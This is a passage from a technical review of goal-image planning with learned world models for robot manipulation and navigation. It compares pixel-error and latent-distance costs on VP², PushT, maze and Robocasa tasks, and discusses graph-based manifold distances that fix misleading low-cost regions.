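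The method also doesn't separate the differences the user cares about from the rest, so the arm adds to the pixel difference whenever its pose doesn't match the goal image. Nair and colleagues expect the method to work less well in scenes with changing light or moving distractors, because the model still has to predict them.

### VP²: better-looking predictions and worse control

Researchers usually compare video models by how closely their predictions resemble real footage. *A Control-Centric Benchmark for Video Prediction* (Tian, Finn and Wu, 2023) tested whether models that score well on such measures also help a robot succeed. Its benchmark, VP², fixes the tasks, the planner and the cost function, so only the video model changes.

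It has 310 task instances in two simulated environments. In robosuite, the robot pushes one of four objects across a table, with 25 instances for each object. In RoboDesk, the robot performs seven tasks at a desk: pressing three buttons, opening a drawer and a sliding door, and pushing two blocks off the table. Every goal image comes from a recorded attempt, and the simulator's internal state determines success.

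The planner predicts ten frames ahead, executes one action and replans. It uses *model-predictive path integral control* (MPPI), which averages all the candidate action sequences, giving exponentially more weight to those with lower cost. Doubling every cost would therefore change the plan, whereas with CEM it would not.

For robosuite, the cost is the squared pixel error summed over the ten predicted frames. For RoboDesk, Tian and colleagues found that adding a success classifier improved planning, so the cost combines 0.5 times the pixel error with 10 times the classifier's output. They chose the weight of 10 using the simulator's exact images, and it may not be best for blurrier predictions.

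They trained three versions of each of two video models, FitVid and SVG′. One version was trained on pixel error alone, and the other two added a small or large penalty based on LPIPS, which measures how much two images differ in the features of a neural network and is meant to reflect human judgement. They then scored the predictions with LPIPS, SSIM, which compares local image structure, and Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the overall statistics of real and generated videos. The table gives FVD (lower is better) and task success for FitVid.

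| Training of FitVid | Robosuite pushes | Red button | Upright block | Sliding door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error only | FVD 30.7, success 65% | FVD 9.0, success 58% | FVD 20.5, success 50% | FVD 15.1, success 38% |
| Small LPIPS penalty | FVD 18.0, success 67% | FVD 5.9, success 82% | FVD 9.8, success 75% | FVD 10.2, success 36% |
| Large LPIPS penalty | FVD 24.3, success 35% | FVD 6.8, success 32% | FVD 7.3, success 83% | FVD 9.8, success 13% |

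On the upright block, success rose as FVD improved, even though LPIPS and SSIM both got slightly worse. On the sliding door, the version with the best FVD had the lowest success rate. On the red button, the large penalty improved FVD compared with training on pixel error alone, but success fell from 58% to 32%.

Comparing the two models shows an even clearer mismatch. On the robosuite pushes, FitVid with the small penalty scored best on all three measures but succeeded 67% of the time, while SVG′ trained on pixel error alone scored much worse on all three and succeeded 80% of the time. Tian and colleagues note that this was a narrow test and that all the models predicted fairly well, so the measures may still separate good models from poor ones.

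A crisp prediction can be physically wrong. In one example, the model predicts that a sliding door will move by itself. The planner searches for candidate actions with good predicted outcomes, so a few such errors can harm planning more than slight blur across every frame.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found this with their video model in *iVideoGPT*. The model had excellent average scores on recordings of the sliding-door task but predicted success for a few attempts that failed. At 64 by 64 pixels, it was hard even for a person to see whether the gripper had touched the handle.

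### What limits the scores on VP²

Tian and colleagues also ran the planner with the simulator as a perfect predictor. Wu and colleagues report success rates for the simulator and six learned video models. On the robosuite pushes, where the planner scored predictions by pixel error alone, success was 93.5% with the simulator and between 55.4% and 82.6% with the learned models. The scoring and search were the same, so prediction errors explain most of that gap.

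On one RoboDesk task, pushing the flat block off the table, the planner succeeded only 13.3% of the time even with exact predictions. Better video prediction alone is therefore unlikely to solve that task with this planner and objective.

The choice of search method also affects success. With SVG′ on the robosuite pushes, a version of CEM that refines its samples by gradient descent reached 87%, a purely gradient-based optimiser reached 48%, and the default planner averaged about 80%. By comparison, Tian and colleagues found no strong trend in success on these tasks as they varied model size from about 2 million to over 300 million parameters. More training data helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

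They also tried penalising candidates on which four copies of a model disagreed, to avoid unreliable predictions. This did slightly better on the upright block, about the same on the green button and slightly worse on the sliding door.

### Later video models

No later model has solved the benchmark. iVideoGPT reached 92.2% on the red button, compared with 76.0% for the best earlier model and 90.0% for the simulator. It also improved on the best earlier drawer result, from 25.3% to 37.5%. But it reached only 16.1% on the sliding door, compared with 57.3% for SVG′, and the two models' averages were about the same. Wu and colleagues attribute the uneven results partly to flaws in the benchmark's classifier.

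*FlowDreamer* (2025), which predicts how the scene will move before it generates the next image, always beat its simpler baseline, but its average was only comparable to those of earlier models. It had trouble predicting precise motion in the robosuite pushes. *ORV* (2025), which adds three-dimensional information about which parts of the scene are occupied, reports the best result on four RoboDesk tasks and the second-best on four other tasks.

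*Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models* (2025) reports higher success across the seven RoboDesk tasks than *AdaWorld* (2025), another recent video model. Success also improved when the planner sampled more action sequences, again with no change to the video model.

The scores in these papers are hard to compare because the set-ups differ. *Co-Evolving Latent Action World Models* used 50 action samples per planning step, whereas the benchmark's default is 200 or 800. *CLAW* (2026) tested five RoboDesk tasks instead of seven and trained on 13,900 videos instead of 35,000.

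*Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) instead replaces the cost function, scoring predicted videos with the help of a model that relates images to text. It reports much higher success than the VP² baseline on the harder RoboDesk tasks. That fits the flat-block result, but the comparison is between whole planning systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the cost function.

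### When pixel error is good enough

The 93.5% success rate on the robosuite pushes shows that pixel error can work well when predictions are exact. The task suits pixel error because the camera is fixed, one object moves a short way, and the goal image comes from a recorded attempt. The arm in that image is posed as it would be after a completed push, so matching the arm probably helps the robot push the object to the right place. A user's own photograph, with the arm parked to one side, would not provide that help.

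Pixel error is therefore a reasonable choice when the camera and lighting are fixed, the moving object is large in the image, and the target is close enough for the object to overlap it within the planning horizon. It also helps if the arm is out of view or its final pose is part of the goal. The block-building robot described earlier succeeded using pixel error on a task where the whole arrangement in the image mattered.

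Planners still use objectives computed on images. *CLAW* ran the VP² pushing tasks in 2026. *Planning in 8 Tokens* (2026) offers a perceptual objective for navigation. Its world model represents each camera frame with at most 16 discrete codes. The planner decodes the last predicted codes into an image and computes the LPIPS distance to the goal image.

Its search is small. Each candidate is a straight path lasting two seconds with a turn at the end, so the planner chooses only the endpoint and the final direction. It samples 80 candidates in a single round, predicts each one three times, and averages the costs to allow for randomness in the model. The images contain no robot arm that could dominate the cost.

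However, scoring plans by their predicted images takes time. *Planning in 8 Tokens* reports that, for one plan, predicting the codes takes 1.34 seconds and turning them back into images takes 3.87 seconds. The planner can skip the second step by comparing the codes directly, and the paper reports that this makes planning only marginally less accurate.

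## Scoring by distance in a learned representation

Pixel error gives every pixel the same weight, so a misplaced arm usually adds more error than a misplaced object. Most newer planners, including LeWorldModel, compare latents instead, so they don't have to generate images. Ideally, the latents also encode where things are and leave out shadows, texture and noise.

Two distances are common. Let ẑ be the last predicted latent, z_g the latent of the goal image, and k an index over the numbers in each:

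- L1 distance: C = Σₖ |ẑ[k] − z_g[k]|
- squared L2 distance: C = Σₖ (ẑ[k] − z_g[k])²

LeWorldModel uses squared L2 distance, while the robot system in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses L1. The choice can change which candidate the planner selects. Suppose one candidate's latent differs from the goal by 3 in a single number, and another's differs by 1 in each of four numbers. The first has the lower L1 distance (3 against 4), but the second has the lower squared L2 distance (4 against 9), because squaring penalizes one large difference more than several small ones.

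Some systems also use the robot's readings of its own position, known as *proprioception*. For these systems, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) define the cost in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* as C = C_image + α·C_robot, where C_robot is the distance between the predicted and goal latents of those readings. They set α to 0.1 on simulated tasks.

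### What each way of training the encoder rewards

An encoder can learn by *reconstruction*. It compresses an image into a latent, a second network rebuilds the image from the latent, and both learn to reduce the pixel error. This favours keeping whatever covers many pixels, so the latents can have the same bias towards large things. When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel, success on PushT fell from 96.0% to 86.0%. They suggest that the extra loss makes the encoder keep visual details that don't matter for control. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 86.0% figure varied by 7.5 points between training runs.

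Another option is to take an existing image encoder, freeze it and train only the predictor. DINOv2, a popular choice, was trained on well over 100 million unlabelled images. Its training rewards features that agree across different crops of the same picture and that help fill in hidden patches. These features are good for telling objects apart, but the training involved no robots or actions.

The third approach is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in his 2022 paper. In the versions that train the encoder and predictor together, both reduce the error in the next latent:

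L_pred = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

This rewards latents that are easy to predict, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details such as camera noise. It can also give every image the same latent, a failure called *collapse*, which makes prediction perfect but the latents useless. A planner with a collapsed encoder would give every candidate a cost of zero.

Training therefore needs a term to prevent collapse. PLDM, a system from Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), uses several. One penalizes any latent coordinate that varies too little across a batch of images, and another penalizes coordinates that duplicate each other. Other terms keep consecutive latents close together and make it possible to infer the action from a pair of them. Maes and colleagues count seven terms, with six weights to tune.

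LeWorldModel's loss is the prediction error, L_pred, plus 0.1 times a single penalty term. The penalty projects the latents onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction are from a standard Gaussian distribution. If every possible projection is Gaussian, the joint distribution of the latents must be too, which rules out collapse.

### Distant states can have nearby latents

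None of these objectives requires states many steps apart to have latents that are far apart. The prediction loss links each state only to the next one, and the anti-collapse terms control only how the latents spread out overall.

A robot moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 100, one step apart. Its encoder could map position x to the point at an angle of 3.4x degrees on a circle of radius 1. Every step forward would then be a rotation by 3.4 degrees, which a predictor can learn exactly. The latents would cover nearly the whole circle, consecutive ones would be close together, and the direction of rotation would reveal the action. With a suitable radius, this encoder would do well on every kind of term in PLDM's objective.

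But if the goal is position 0, the squared distance is 3.97 from position 50 and only 0.12 from position 100, the far end of the corridor. Position 100 scores slightly better than position 6. A planner that starts at position 80 would move away from the goal.

LeWorldModel's penalty would rule out this encoder, because points on a circle are not Gaussian. It would still allow any arrangement of states within a Gaussian cloud, as long as the predictor could model it. Even latents that recorded the robot's position accurately could mislead the planner in a building, because points on either side of a wall are close in position but may be many steps apart. For this reason, some later systems retrain the encoder or replace the distance.

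### DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWorldModel

In 2024, Zhou, Pan and colleagues introduced DINO-WM, which predicts DINOv2's features for every patch of the image. In the small version that Terver and colleagues started from, a latent is 256 vectors of 384 numbers, or 98,304 numbers in total. According to Terver and colleagues, DINO-WM did better at reaching goal images than DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two well-known systems that normally learn from rewards but were given none in this comparison.

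PLDM learns its encoder from the robot's own recordings. Sobal and colleagues tested it on simulated two-dimensional navigation. It generalized better than reinforcement-learning methods trained to reach goals, especially when the recordings showed poor behaviour.

LeWorldModel also trains its encoder from scratch. The whole system has about 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM because each of its latents has only 192 numbers.

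Maes and colleagues compared all three in simulation. On PushT, LeWorldModel succeeded 96.0% of the time, DINO-WM 92.0% and PLDM 78.0%. These are averages over three training runs, each tested on the same 50 pairs of start and goal. LeWorldModel also came first on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to match a pose. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube, although LeWorldModel did better when both used the same amount of computation.

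LeWorldModel came last in the simplest environment, the two rooms with a door. Maes and colleagues suspect the Gaussian penalty, because a position in two rooms takes only two numbers and may not vary in enough ways to fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian. But a simple readout recovered the robot's position from LeWorldModel's latents as accurately as from PLDM's. The latents contained the information needed for the task, so the fault must lie in the predictor, the search or the distance.

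The PushT ranking is weaker evidence about encoders than it appears, because details of the predictor can matter as much as the choice between systems. During training, LeWorldModel's predictor randomly switches off 10% of its units. Without this, success fell from 96% to 78%, the same as PLDM's. A smaller predictor gave 80.7% and a larger one 86.7%. All these versions of LeWorldModel used the same training loss and the same distance.

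### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

V-JEPA 2-AC applied latent distances to real robot arms. Its encoder, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the latents of hidden regions. Its developers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor that takes actions into account. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), this training used less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, which came from DROID, a public collection of real robot-arm movements.

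The resulting system could grasp and move objects with Franka arms, a common research model, in places where it had collected no data and without any task-specific training or reward. At each step, its planner searches over four numbers, three for the gripper's movement and one for how far it closes. The planner also limits the size of each movement, which Terver and colleagues found useful and adopted.

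The user supplies subgoal images for picking up an object and putting it down, so the latent distance only has to guide the arm through one stage at a time, such as moving the gripper to the cup. With these subgoals, the system outperformed Octo, an existing policy. This is good evidence that latent distance can guide a real arm through a short stage, but the user had already worked out the order of the stages when choosing the subgoals.

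Terver and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind the published results. Part of the training was supposed to teach the predictor to continue from its own first prediction, but it taught the predictor to repeat that prediction instead. They fixed the bug and retrained the model, which then planned much better on their recordings of a real arm. Yet when they decoded predictions into images, the images from the published version looked about as good as those from the corrected models.

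### What mattered in Terver and colleagues' study

Terver and colleagues started from DINO-WM without proprioception, varied one component at a time, and then combined the best choices. Their simulated tasks included navigating a maze, getting past a wall with a door, PushT, and two Metaworld tasks in which an arm has to reach a point. They also trained models on DROID and tested them, without further training, in Robocasa, a simulated kitchen. The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations in brackets. The V-JEPA 2-AC figures are for the corrected model.

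| Task | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 81.6 (3.4) | not tested | 83.9 (2.3) |
| Wall with a door | 64.1 (4.6) | not tested | 78.8 (3.9) |
| PushT | 66.0 (4.7) | not tested | 70.2 (2.8) |
| Metaworld, reach | 44.8 (8.9) | not tested | 58.2 (9.3) |
| Metaworld, reach past a wall | 35.1 (9.4) | not tested | 41.6 (10.0) |
| Robocasa, reach | 19.1 (13.4) | 16.2 (8.3) | 25.4 (16.6) |
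| Robocasa, place | 21.7 (7.2) | 33.1 (7.2) | 30.7 (8.0) |

The improvement is clear on the wall task. Elsewhere it is often no larger than the variation between training runs and checkpoints, and on Robocasa's placing task the corrected V-JEPA 2-AC did slightly better.

Squared L2 distance usually beat L1. For the best combination, switching from squared L2 to L1 reduced the success rate from 78.8% to 46.7% on the wall task and from 70.2% to 63.4% on PushT, but only from 58.2% to 55.1% on the first Metaworld task. DINO-WM did marginally better with L1 on that Metaworld task. The gap on the wall task may be large because the moving agent is tiny. Its position may affect only a few patches, and squared distance gives more weight to a large difference in a few places. Terver and colleagues don't test this explanation.

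The choice of search method made an even bigger difference. On the wall task, DINO-WM succeeded 64.1% of the time with CEM and 0.1% with Adam, which adjusts the actions by following the slope of the cost. With Adam, the agent ran into the wall or got stuck at the edge of the image, where every small change raised the cost. But on the first Metaworld task, Adam reached 62.0% and CEM only 44.8%. In that task the arm can move straight towards the goal, and the cost falls fairly smoothly as it does. These comparisons used the same model and distance, so a low success rate with one search method doesn't show that the distance is bad.

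Terver and colleagues compared encoders of the same size that divided each frame into the same number of patches. The DINO image encoders clearly outperformed the V-JEPA video encoders. The researchers attribute this to DINO's sharper separation of objects, which means that only a few patches change when an object moves. The newer DINOv3 beat DINOv2 only on realistic images.

Models that included proprioception, the robot's readings of its own state, performed consistently better on the tasks where Terver and colleagues could test them. Without these readings, the arm in Metaworld reached the area around the goal and then oscillated. The last few centimetres of movement barely changed the image's latent, so the planner had little information to guide it. Position readings still distinguish such small differences.

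**Rollout training.** A predictor normally learns from the latents of real frames, but during planning it has to build on its own predictions. Training it on its own predictions as well reduces this mismatch. In simulation, including predictions two steps ahead helped, but going further made results worse. On DROID, six steps worked best.

Terver and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the prediction error after H steps:

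error ≤ δ(Λᴴ − 1)/(Λ − 1)

Here δ is the largest error in a single step from a true latent, and Λ is the largest factor by which one step can multiply an existing error. If δ is 0.01, the error after six steps can be up to 0.10 when Λ is 1.2 and up to 0.21 when Λ is 1.5. They conjecture that longer rollouts in training lower Λ but raise δ. The trade would be worthwhile for messy real recordings but not for clean simulations, where the errors are already small.

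Larger encoders and predictors didn't help in simulation but did on DROID. In one Metaworld example, the latent distance to the goal varied about ten times less, in relative terms, with a large encoder than with a small one. The smaller variation could change the ranking of candidates only if the prediction errors didn't shrink in proportion.

Better prediction did not always lead to better planning. In one experiment on the wall task, two ways of feeding actions into the predictor gave identical prediction losses, but one led to significantly higher success. With the other, the planner occasionally picked extremely large actions. The prediction loss is an average over recorded movements, so it may be a poor measure of accuracy on the unusual movements that a search can find.

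### Keeping too little or too much

If the encoder discards the position of a small object, the distance is useless for moving that object. If the encoder keeps everything in the image, differences that don't matter to the user increase the distance. Because the encoder learns without a task, it can't adapt to what the user wants. For example, a cup's colour is irrelevant when there is only one cup, but essential when the user wants the red cup rather than the blue one.

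Maes and colleagues tested what the latents contained by training small networks, called *probes*, to read physical quantities from them. In the cube environment, a probe recovered the cube's position from LeWorldModel's latents with a correlation of 0.999. For the cube's rotation about the vertical axis, the correlation was only 0.16 with LeWorldModel's latents and 0.30 with DINO-WM's. If the goal image shows the cube turned by 30 degrees, LeWorldModel's distance probably can't favour a plan that turns it. The gripper's rotation was also largely missing from LeWorldModel's latents (0.21) but present in DINO-WM's (0.92). Both encoders preserved how far the gripper was open.

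A probe can show that information is present, but not how much it affects the distance. Suppose an encoder produces one vector per patch, the arm covers 25 patches and the object covers two, and each mismatched patch adds 1 to the squared distance. Counting both the old and new positions, a misplaced arm adds 50 and a misplaced object adds 4. This is the same imbalance as with pixels, even though a probe could locate the object exactly. Real patch features also depend on their surroundings, so the numbers would be less exact, but nothing in their training gives extra weight to the object the user wants to move.

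Another experiment by Maes and colleagues gives a rough idea of these weights. They changed recordings partway through, by giving an object a new colour or abruptly moving things to random positions, and measured how far the next latent was from the predicted one. With LeWorldModel, the jump in position increased this distance significantly in all three environments, while the colour change had a weaker, non-significant effect. This difference is roughly what a planner needs when colour doesn't matter. With DINO-WM, both changes had significant effects in the two simpler environments, but neither did in the cube environment. The measurement also includes ordinary prediction error, which may have hidden the effect of the cube's jump.

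In Robocasa, robots planning with Terver and colleagues' models rarely picked up an object because the predicted gripper position was slightly off, which matters most with small objects. In a Metaworld task of moving an object between bins, the decoded prediction showed the arm carrying the object, but in the simulator the arm reached the target without it. These are primarily prediction errors, but the planner counted the predicted grasp as a success.

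Adding proprioception gives the gripper's position more weight, but it makes the goal more specific. The user has to supply the robot's proprioceptive readings at the goal as well as a picture.

### What the tests make easy

Latent distance performs best on tests that avoid some of its difficulties. In their comparison, Maes and colleagues took the goal image from the same recording as the start, 25 steps later, so it was easier to match than a picture a user might supply.

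Terver and colleagues chose PushT goals that the recording reached within the planning horizon, because their planners didn't handle longer tasks well. Robocasa's pick-and-place tasks were also too long, so the researchers made easier ones in which the arm and the object started closer to the target. A person then performed each task by remote control to produce the goal image. The researchers also had to match the simulated camera to DROID's viewpoint before their models could predict well.

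The maze and wall tasks are a harder test in one respect, because the simulator picked their start and goal positions at random. The best combination still succeeded about 80% of the time on both, so the success of latent distance doesn't depend entirely on using goals from the same recording. But these are simple two-dimensional scenes in which hardly anything except the agent changes.

The test conditions also affect comparisons between papers. DINO-WM scored 92% on PushT in Maes and colleagues' test and 66% in Terver and colleagues' test. The first test allowed 50 steps to reach a goal 25 steps away, enough for a second plan after the first. The second allowed 30 steps and a single plan, with no chance to correct mistakes. The search settings differed as well, so the 26-point difference can't be attributed to any one cause.

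For their test on real recordings, Terver and colleagues filmed 16 videos of a Franka arm and measured how closely the planner's movements matched the recorded ones. Converting their scores back to errors gives averages of about 0.051 for DINO-WM, 0.046 for the corrected V-JEPA 2-AC and 0.040 for the best combination. No robot carried out these plans, so the test did not measure task success, and a different route that worked equally well would have counted as an error.

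Distance to the goal matters most. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* reports that LeWorldModel's success rate in the two-room environment fell from 91% to 27% when the goal offset grew from 25 steps to 75, even though the robot had proportionally more time. According to the paper, the offset is only a loose measure of difficulty, since the same number of recorded steps can take the robot across the room or leave it almost where it started.

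## Finding whether the prediction, the distance or the search is at fault

LeWorldModel's falling success rate in the two-room maze doesn't show whether the prediction, the distance or the search is at fault, but a researcher with a simulator can test for each in turn:

1. Put the agent or object in many known states, encode an image of each one, and compute its cost for a fixed goal. This step uses no predictions and no search, so any low-cost region far from the goal is the fault of the distance.
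2. Compare these costs with the true distance to the goal. If they agree only near the goal, the planner has little to guide it on longer tasks.
3. Check whether the latents contain the state at all. If they do, a different cost on the same latents may be enough. If they don't, the encoder needs retraining.
4. Run the same planner with an oracle predictor. Failures that disappear were due to prediction errors, and the rest are due to the cost or the search.
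5. Give the search more candidates. If success rises, the planner was missing good plans. If it barely changes, the cost is the more likely cause, though the larger search may still be too small.

Zunzhi You and colleagues ran all of these tests on LeWorldModel in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*. The maze is a convenient first case because its image depends only on the agent's position, so the whole cost function can be plotted on a two-dimensional map.

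### False low-cost regions

You et al. placed the agent at 1,882 free positions on a grid, spaced four pixels apart. They encoded an image of each position and computed its squared latent distance to the goal image. The latent distance was small around the goal, as it should be, and rose steeply a short way out, but it was also small at some positions far from the goal.

These false low-cost regions trapped the agent, which got stuck in one part of the maze in every failed attempt. In one example, it stopped in a pocket beside the doorway, 83 pixels from the goal along the shortest path, where the cost was among the lowest 3% on the map. To leave such a region, the agent has to pass through places with a higher cost. The planner looks only 25 steps ahead, so a candidate that starts to leave can score worse than one that stays.

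Other encoders have the same problem. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) includes similar maps for DINOv2 and for I-JEPA, another pretrained image encoder. For both encoders, the cost was often informative near the goal but could favour a similar-looking position on the wrong side of a wall. In the paper's own two-room maze, a planner using I-JEPA latents reached 21 of 25 goals in the agent's own room and 6 of 25 in the other room.

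### Comparing the cost with true distance

A map shows where the cost is misleading. A rank correlation such as Spearman's measures how misleading it is by comparing two orderings of the same items. The correlation is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For one goal, You and colleagues compared each position's cost with the length of its shortest path to the goal. The correlation was 0.91 among positions within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 across the whole maze, where positions farther away tended, if anything, to have slightly lower costs.

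Singh found the same pattern in a separately trained copy of the model, using 7,140 pairs of positions. The average latent distance was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart and 20.7 for those 100 to 120 units apart, but fell to 19.9 for those more than 150 units apart. The overall rank correlation was 0.445, or 0.423 with the weights Maes and colleagues released. Both correlations are higher than −0.17 partly because Singh measured straight-line distance, which ignores the wall, and pooled many goals instead of using one.

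If the cost falls with distance when the agent is far from its goal, minimizing it can lead the agent farther away. In Singh's test with goals 100 steps away, 26 of the 37 failed attempts ended farther from the goal than they began. Singh also compared four trained models, and their success at this distance fell in the same order as their rank correlation, from 80% at a correlation of 0.872 to 14% at 0.423. Among the three models with a published prediction error, the one with the largest error planned best. But the comparison covers only four models, which also differed in how many past frames they used and how they encoded actions.

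The other LeWorldModel tasks are harder to map because their states take more than two numbers to describe. You et al. instead compared about 100 million pairs of recorded frames for each task. On all four tasks, the median cost rose with physical distance over a short range and then levelled off. For the cube and the T-shaped block, the physical distance was approximate because it added the distance from the arm or pusher to the object and the object's distance from its goal, but left out the effort of grasping the cube or getting behind the block.

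### The latents still contain the position

Singh's results agree with Maes and colleagues' earlier finding that the encoder retains the agent's position, so a loss of that information is unlikely to explain a poor correlation. A linear probe fitted on 350 positions and tested on 150 others had an average error of only 1.7 units.

You et al. reached the same conclusion without fitting anything to known positions. They reduced the 192-number latents to two-dimensional maps in five ways. Three methods, Isomap, t-SNE and UMAP, work from each latent's nearest neighbours. Their maps recovered the layout of the rooms, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between distances on the map and physical distances. One of the other two methods preserves the directions of greatest variation, and the other preserves the straight-line distances between all latents. Their maps folded the rooms over each other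 and had correlations of only 0.52 and 0.32.

This suggests that nearby latents do represent nearby positions, and that only the longer distances are misleading. You et al. propose that the latents lie near a curved surface, or *manifold*, within the 192-dimensional space. Two latents can then be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like points on a crumpled sheet of paper, so the planner should measure distance along the surface.

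### A cost that follows the training data

To estimate this distance, You and colleagues built a graph from 5,000 training images, each from a different recording:

1. Encode each image into a latent vᵢ, which becomes a node of the graph.
2. Join two nodes if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. The length of the link is the straight-line distance between their latents.
3. If the graph is in separate pieces, join them by the shortest available links.
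4. Compute Dᵢⱼ, the length of the shortest route through the graph, for every pair of nodes.

During planning, let q be a candidate's last predicted latent and g the goal latent. If they are close enough to be in each other's neighbourhood, the cost is simply ‖q − g‖. Otherwise it is

C(q, g) = min over i, j of ‖q − vᵢ‖ + Dᵢⱼ + ‖vⱼ − g‖

where i ranges over the four nodes nearest to q, and j over the four nearest to g. The cost therefore measures a step onto the graph, a route along it and a step off at the goal. "In each other's neighbourhood" means that ‖q − g‖ is no greater than the distance from either latent to its own 15th-nearest node.

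The circular corridor from the previous section shows why this helps. Its latents run 340 degrees around a circle of radius 1, so squared distance puts the far end, position 100, almost next to the goal at position 0. Suppose every position has a node linked only to its closest neighbours. The route to the goal from position 100 then follows the circle and is about 5.9 long, compared with about 3.0 from position 50. A planner that starts at position 80 would now move towards the goal.

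Linking each node to too many neighbours would bring back the original mistake. Only 20 degrees separate the two ends of the corridor, so position 100 is the sixth-nearest node to position 0, and a graph with 15 neighbours per node would link the two ends directly.

### Results, and a check on the explanation

You et al. changed only the cost function and kept the same encoder, predictor and search. They tested 300 pairs of start and goal images for each task and offset, with three runs per pair, and allowed each run twice as many steps as the recording took. In the maze, the start and goal were always in different rooms. The table gives success rates in percent.

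| Task | Goal offset | Squared distance | Control | Graph cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 25 | 91.4 | 86.6 | 99.8 |
| Two rooms | 75 | 27.3 | 41.3 | 94.6 |
| Reacher | 25 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Reacher | 100 | 80.6 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Cube | 25 | 47.6 | 44.1 | 57.9 |
| Cube | 100 | 34.8 | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| PushT | 25 | 90.6 | 88.2 | 91.2 |
| PushT | 100 | 12.8 | 9.8 | 27.9 |

The graph cost includes the distance from the predicted latent to the nearest nodes, so it penalizes predictions unlike anything in the training data. This penalty alone might help by steering the planner away from actions whose outcomes the world model predicts badly. To test this, the control keeps the penalty but replaces Dᵢⱼ with the straight-line distance between the same two nodes. The control helped somewhat in the maze at the longest offset, but most of the gain there, and nearly all of the gain on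 the other tasks, came from measuring distance along the graph.

The graph cost adds little computation, since the shortest routes are worked out in advance. Each plan took at most 7% longer.

The Cube figures are lower than in most published tests because You and colleagues left out starting states that already met the success criterion. They cite a count in which 38% of randomly drawn Cube pairs already met it. When they followed the original LeWorldModel protocol, which keeps these pairs, squared distance succeeded on 68.0% of Cube attempts and the graph cost on 78.7%. That protocol uses only an offset of 25, and the graph cost brought no clear gain on Reacher or PushT.

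### Planning with exact predictions

The graph cost might still be compensating for a poor predictor in some other way. To test this, You and colleagues copied the simulator's state, carried out every candidate in the copy, and encoded the resulting image. This is slow, so they used one set of 100 pairs and a single run per pair. The table gives the number of successes out of 100.

| Task and goal offset | Squared distance, learned model | Squared distance, exact | Graph cost, learned model | Graph cost, exact |
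|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, 25 | 92 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Two rooms, 75 | 24 | 19 | 94 | 100 |
| Cube, 25 | 44 | 56 | 59 | 76 |
| Cube, 100 | 31 | 38 | 50 | 74 |
| PushT, 25 | 90 | 94 | 88 | 95 |
| PushT, 50 | 43 | 58 | 61 | 84 |
| PushT, 100 | 14 | 13 | 28 | 36 |

In the maze, planning with squared distance still worked poorly when the predictions were exact, while planning with the graph cost solved every pair. The predictor must therefore have caused the six failures with the graph cost at an offset of 75.

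On Cube, the predictor and the distance were both at fault. At an offset of 100, exact predictions alone added 7 successes and the graph cost alone added 19, but together they added 43. Better predictions evidently help more when the planner also uses a better cost, so testing exact predictions only with the usual distance would have suggested that prediction hardly mattered.

Surprisingly, exact predictions made squared distance perform slightly worse in the maze. At an offset of 25, the planner failed on 11 pairs that it had solved with the learned model and solved three that it had missed. In all 11 failures, the agent stopped beside the doorway, between 32 and 68 pixels from the goal. On a straight line from there to the goal, the true value of the objective rises before it falls. You et al. suggest that errors in the learned model sometimes made moving on score better than staying, so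 the agent got past the doorway by luck, which exact predictions prevented. Only 14 pairs changed outcome, so some of the drop could be due to chance.

Whether the cost or the search is to blame for these failures is partly a matter of definition. At an offset of 25, the recorded route is exactly as long as the planning horizon, so at least one plan should end at the goal, where the cost is zero. A perfect search would find that plan, which is why *IMWM* attributed a similar drop to the search. But the false low-cost region on the way makes the plan hard to find. At an offset of 75, most goals are too far to reach within a single plan, so even a perfect search depends on how the cost ranks the places in between.

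It also helps to check which predicted state the planner scores before blaming the distance. If the planner scores the final state of its plan but replans before completing it, the robot may never reach the scored state. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found that scoring the state at the end of the executed part fixed planning on PushT and in the two-room maze. Replanning early can't explain the failures above, because You and colleagues' planner carried out all 25 steps of each plan.

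### Enlarging the search

You and your colleagues then ran the search using squared distance with up to four times as many candidates, at the longest offset of each task. Success rose by at most 3.2 percentage points and stayed well below what the graph cost achieved with the normal number of candidates. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) reports a similar result in a different maze with goals 200 steps away. Planning towards the distant goal succeeded 12% of the time, and 9% of the time with a stronger search. Planning towards a nearby point on a graph route to the goal succeeded 85% of the time.

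On short tasks, the search is more often at fault. Jia and colleagues used a more direct test than adding candidates. They checked whether a known solution scored better than every candidate the search had tried. If it did, they counted a search failure, and if not, a scoring failure.

They applied this test to PushT tasks with goals 30 steps away, within the planning horizon. With DINO-WM, 29 of 34 failures were search failures, as were 19 of 25 on a task with a wall and a door. When they doubled the distance to the goal on PushT, half of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures. On Metaworld, the known solution never scored better than the search's candidates.

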